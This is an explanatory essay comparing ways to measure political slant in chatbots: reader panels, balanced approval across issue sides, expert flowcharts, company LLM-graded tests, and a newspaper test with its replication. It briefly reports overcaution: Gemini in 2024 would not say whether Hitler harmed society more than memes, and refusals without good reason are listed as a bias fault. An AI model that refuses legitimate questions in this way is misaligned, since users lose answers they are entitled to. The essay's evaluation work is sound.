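People disagree about whether chatbots' answers lean to one political side, and the question has practical consequences. In July 2025, the White House told government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and AI companies now publish slant scores for their own models. A reputation for bias also makes a chatbot less useful for correcting mistaken beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken economic belief they held. The conversations helped correct the belief, but the correction was 28% smaller among people who had read a short message saying the model was biased against their party.

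An evaluator first has to decide what "neutral" means. It could mean that readers see no slant, that people on both sides of the issue approve of the answer, or that the answer meets a written standard. The same answer can pass one test and fail another. None of the studies below uses a panel median as its label, though two published data from which an evaluator could calculate one.

### Asking readers whether an answer is slanted

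In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall gave 24 models questions on 30 political topics, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans then compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model wrote them, making 18 judgments each and 180,126 in total. Hall explains in *AI’s Political Architecture* that readers said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and that a model's score is the average of their judgments.

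The average works better than the median for a question like this. Suppose readers can answer only "left", "neither" or "right", scored −1, 0 and 1, and 45% say left, 40% neither and 15% right. The average is −0.30, which shows a clear lean, but the median is 0. With three options, the median is neutral unless at least half the readers see a slant in the same direction. An evaluator who wants to use the median needs a finer scale, such as the nine-point one used in earlier examples.

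Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that readers placed nearly every model's answer on the left for 18 of the 30 questions. They saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. They saw the second-largest left slant in models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises unbiased answers. When the researchers repeated the survey with models available by late summer 2025, readers rated xAI's Grok the most left-leaning.

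The researchers also tried to reduce the slant by instructing the models to take a neutral stance. The models then used more ambivalent language, and readers saw less slant and rated the answers as better. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

The sample was nationally representative, but Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats did, so the overall average depends partly on how many people from each party are on the panel. Publishing one figure for each party, as Hall does, lets readers see the difference.

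### When both sides have to approve

A panel can call an answer unslanted even though most people on one side of the issue dislike it. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality in a way that prevents this. They divide people by their own position on the issue and calculate each side's average approval of an answer, s₁ and s₂. They then discard any answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

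Suppose 101 people, 61 who support a wealth tax and 40 who oppose it, read an answer that argues mostly for the tax. Among supporters, 55 rate its slant 5 ("no slant") and 6 rate it 6. Among opponents, 10 rate it 5 and 30 rate it 3, which is well to the left. The median is 5, so the label is "no slant". The item also passes both earlier checks for split panels.

Everyone then says how far they agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The thirty opponents who saw a left slant disagree, which counts as 0.25, and everyone else agrees, which counts as 0.75. Supporters therefore average 0.75, and opponents average (30 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.75) / 40, or 0.375. The table compares this answer with two others:

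| Answer | Median slant | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues mostly for the tax | 5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Gives one paragraph to each side | 5 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Refuses to discuss the tax | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The median gives all three answers the same label, while balanced approval picks the two-paragraph answer. The refusal has no gap, but it isn't on the frontier because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer.

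The median also depends on the size of each side. If the panel had 70 opponents and 31 supporters who answered in the same proportions, about 53 people would rate the first answer a 3, and the label would become 3. The approval scores wouldn't change, because each side has its own average. An evaluator who prefers medians can get much of the same protection by taking a separate median for each side. For the first answer, those medians are 5 among supporters and 3 among opponents.

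Stray and colleagues tested their definition on 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the ordinary answers of five models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one for each side of the issue and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each. Through the recruitment site Prolific, 7,434 Americans gave their own position on four issues and rated one anonymous answer on each. The table shows some of the average approval scores:

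| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's ordinary answers and the balanced answers have the same small gap, but both sides liked the balanced answers more. The balanced answer came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%.

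People approve most of answers that take their own side. On average, their approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower. The gap was 26% among conservatives on abortion, where some people apparently objected to hearing the other side at all. The average gap shrank to 2% or less when people rated whether the answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it.

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. That is mild approval, not the high approval Stray and colleagues describe, because 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree". Each answer had only about 19 raters, or roughly nine on each side. If ratings within a side have a standard deviation of 0.3, the gap between the sides on a single answer has a standard error of about 0.14. The dataset is good for comparing models across all issues, but evaluators shouldn't use it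 to label individual answers.

Dividing people by issue rather than by party also matters, because many participants took the liberal side on one issue and the conservative side on another. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the general left–right divide, so a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans won't necessarily be balanced on those questions.

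### Experts and written standards

Readers can report how an answer strikes them, but they may not notice a missing argument. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts and turned their reasoning into a flowchart for judging neutrality. The flowchart starts with the type of prompt. If a user asks for an essay in favour of a policy, the neutral response is to write it rather than refuse. A question about what the government should do requires a balanced answer, and a question with a false premise requires a correction.

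Two experts separately applied the flowchart to about 160 answers in a test set and gave each answer a yes-or-no verdict. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, above the team's target of 0.67, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 0.83, so the true level could be below the target. They agreed less, at 0.65, on whether the answers that failed leaned left, right or neither.

When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert decided. The team didn't calculate a median, but for a yes-or-no verdict this procedure gives the same label as the median of three independent votes. The senior expert's vote may not have been independent, and a panel of three is small. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that equally qualified experts might have produced different labels.

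The team then fitted an LLM judge to the experts' labels. On the test set, the judge had an F1 score of 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for the direction of the lean. (F1 combines how often a verdict is correct with how many of the cases deserving that verdict the judge finds. A perfect score is 1.) On a different task, rating the sources that chatbots cite, a judge built with expert guidance did much better than two built without it. The paper gives no such comparison for neutrality, so it's unclear how much the experts' reasoning improved those verdicts.

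OpenAI and Anthropic also use written standards, but their main scores come from language models and not from a panel. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic written from five political angles. A version of GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
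- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as requests for essays defending rival health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether the tested model helped both sides equally well, acknowledged opposing views and avoided refusing. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

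Anthropic also compared graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts, while human graders in a similar test agreed with one another on 85%. As with human panels, this agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that, under the same instructions, Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether both essays are equally substantial and well presented.

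Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and says that language models' ratings often differ from the slant Americans see in the same text. But a written standard shows developers which fault to fix, unlike a median rating of 4, and costs much less to apply. Hall accepts that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly. A reasonable compromise is to use a written standard for routine testing and check it against a human panel whenever the models change substantially.

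### The Washington Post's test and a replication

In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test based on Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions. Schaul (2026) explains in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the models had to answer in no more than 30 words. The original study used the same instructions with a longer limit. One reporter, rather than a panel, read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post published the share of each kind.

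OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left side in 43% and both sides in 57%. OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic replied that most people don't use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context.

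A critic repeated the test and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. With the Post's full instructions, the critic got similar figures. The share of left-only answers then fell as the critic removed the constraints:

| Test | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
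| Without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

For GPT-5.5, removing the instructions accounts for 46 of the 64 points. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second argument, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini usually fitted both sides into the same space. The critic also found signs that "Do not give the essay a title" mattered, perhaps because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one position, though that difference was within the margin of error. The Post's result fairly describes very short answers, but not the answers users get when they set no limit.

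There isn't much doubt about the coding. A small OpenAI model agreed with the Post's reporter on 98% of answers, and the critic's main LLM judge matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels. The dispute is about what those labels measure. As one reader of the replication pointed out, the Post's rule counts an answer as balanced if it mentions both sides and then recommends the left-wing policy.

The critic rescored the answers under stricter rules, using OpenAI and Anthropic models as judges. With the fringe questions removed, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers still showed some preference for the left, but only 15.8% omitted the right entirely. For Claude, the figures were 29.5% and 0%. An evaluator could truthfully report that GPT-5.5 was one-sided in about a sixth of its answers or that it leaned left in nearly three-quarters of them, so the evaluator has to state the definition beside the number.

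### Choosing the political questions

The last step in the replication changed the questions rather than how the models answered. One of the Post's questions asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The test treats "yes" as the right-leaning answer, but the critic argues that most Republicans would say no. The test then counts opposition to conquest as a left-only answer even if both parties share that view.

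The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. That left 95 answers from each model, apparently five to each of 19 questions. If the full set had 150 answers, GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers, 36 of them to the 11 questions that the critic removed. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to those same questions.

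This kind of rule is sensible, but the critic applied it after the Post had published its results, and the choice of 30% affects the score. An evaluator should choose the threshold before testing any model and also report the result without the filter. The rule can also let through questions that hardly divide the parties. If 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans favour the left-leaning answer while 35% of Republicans favour the other, the question passes even though most people in both parties agree. Requiring the two parties' majorities to disagree would exclude it. But that stricter rule would remove issues that divide people within each party, which an evaluator may want to keep in a benchmark based on issue positions.

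### Comparing the methods

As with other opinion labels, one check is whether different methods agree. The table compares four of them on three families of models:

| Method | Gemini | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slant seen by readers, first 2025 survey | Smallest, by company | Largest, by company | Second largest, by company |
| Even-handedness on paired requests | 97% | 89% | 96% |
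| Liberal approval minus conservative approval | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Answers of up to 30 words | Both sides in over 90% | Left only in 80% | Left only more often than right only |

All four methods make GPT look more slanted than Gemini. The studies tested different versions of each model, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a result that holds across such different methods is unlikely to come from one panel or one wording.

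The methods give different results for Grok, possibly because they measure different things. A model scores well on Anthropic's test if it helps people on both sides equally well when they ask for an argument. A model could do that and still favour the left when someone asks a neutral question, which would show up in the survey of readers. A developer who publishes only one of these measures can choose the one on which its model does better.

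To base a label on a median, an evaluator could ask people from each side of an issue to rate anonymous answers on a nine-point scale, then publish both sides' medians. The evaluator should randomly assign some raters to answers written with a length limit and others to answers written without one, as in split-ballot tests of question wording. For a known-groups test, the evaluator can include answers deliberately written to favor one side, which should move both medians in the expected direction.

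### The middle of opinion is not the truth

The main objection to all of these panels is that an answer can look neutral and be wrong. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler had harmed society more than Elon Musk's memes. An accurate answer can also look slanted. The LessWrong critic argues that ample evidence shows tariffs tend to do harm, and that Republicans used to cite it. Reporting this evidence now makes a model appear to lean left, even though the evidence hasn't changed. The political middle also differs between countries. Many conservatives outside the United States, for example, support public health care.

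One reply is that an opinion label isn't meant to measure truth. This defends the label as a measure of opinion, but it doesn't justify using it as a training target. A developer who trains a model to score 5 on everything may teach it to be vague about established facts.

Another reply is to leave out factual questions. Stray and colleagues, for instance, ask whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that readers were mistaking facts for bias, saying that their topics are mainly about values and that members of both parties saw slant. Choosing such topics helps, but few political questions are purely about values. Whether to keep the death penalty depends partly on whether it deters murder. Democrats might also see an accurate statement as left-leaning because their own side often makes it.

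Stray and colleagues hypothesize that balanced approval may itself encourage accuracy, because each side has a reason to reject falsehoods that help the other. This wouldn't work for a false belief that both sides share.

The most practical solution is to test accuracy separately, as Hall recommends. Experts could check an answer's factual claims before a panel rates its slant. An answer with a serious error would fail even if both sides' medians were 5. An accurate answer that readers found slanted would keep its accuracy score, and the developer could then look for a fairer way to present the same facts instead of removing them.

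The problem of values remains. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that full neutrality can only be approximated. Other critics say a middle position tends to favour the status quo or the stronger side. Someone who thinks one side of a dispute is deeply unjust has no reason to accept the midpoint as fair. Stray and colleagues reply that neutrality is useful because it lets people who disagree trust the same source of information, which doesn't require the midpoint to be morally right. Hall accepts that some facts and principles should outweigh perceived slant, and advises companies to decide which values they won't compromise on. If a company publishes those values before testing, readers can tell a deliberate exception from a bias it failed to notice.
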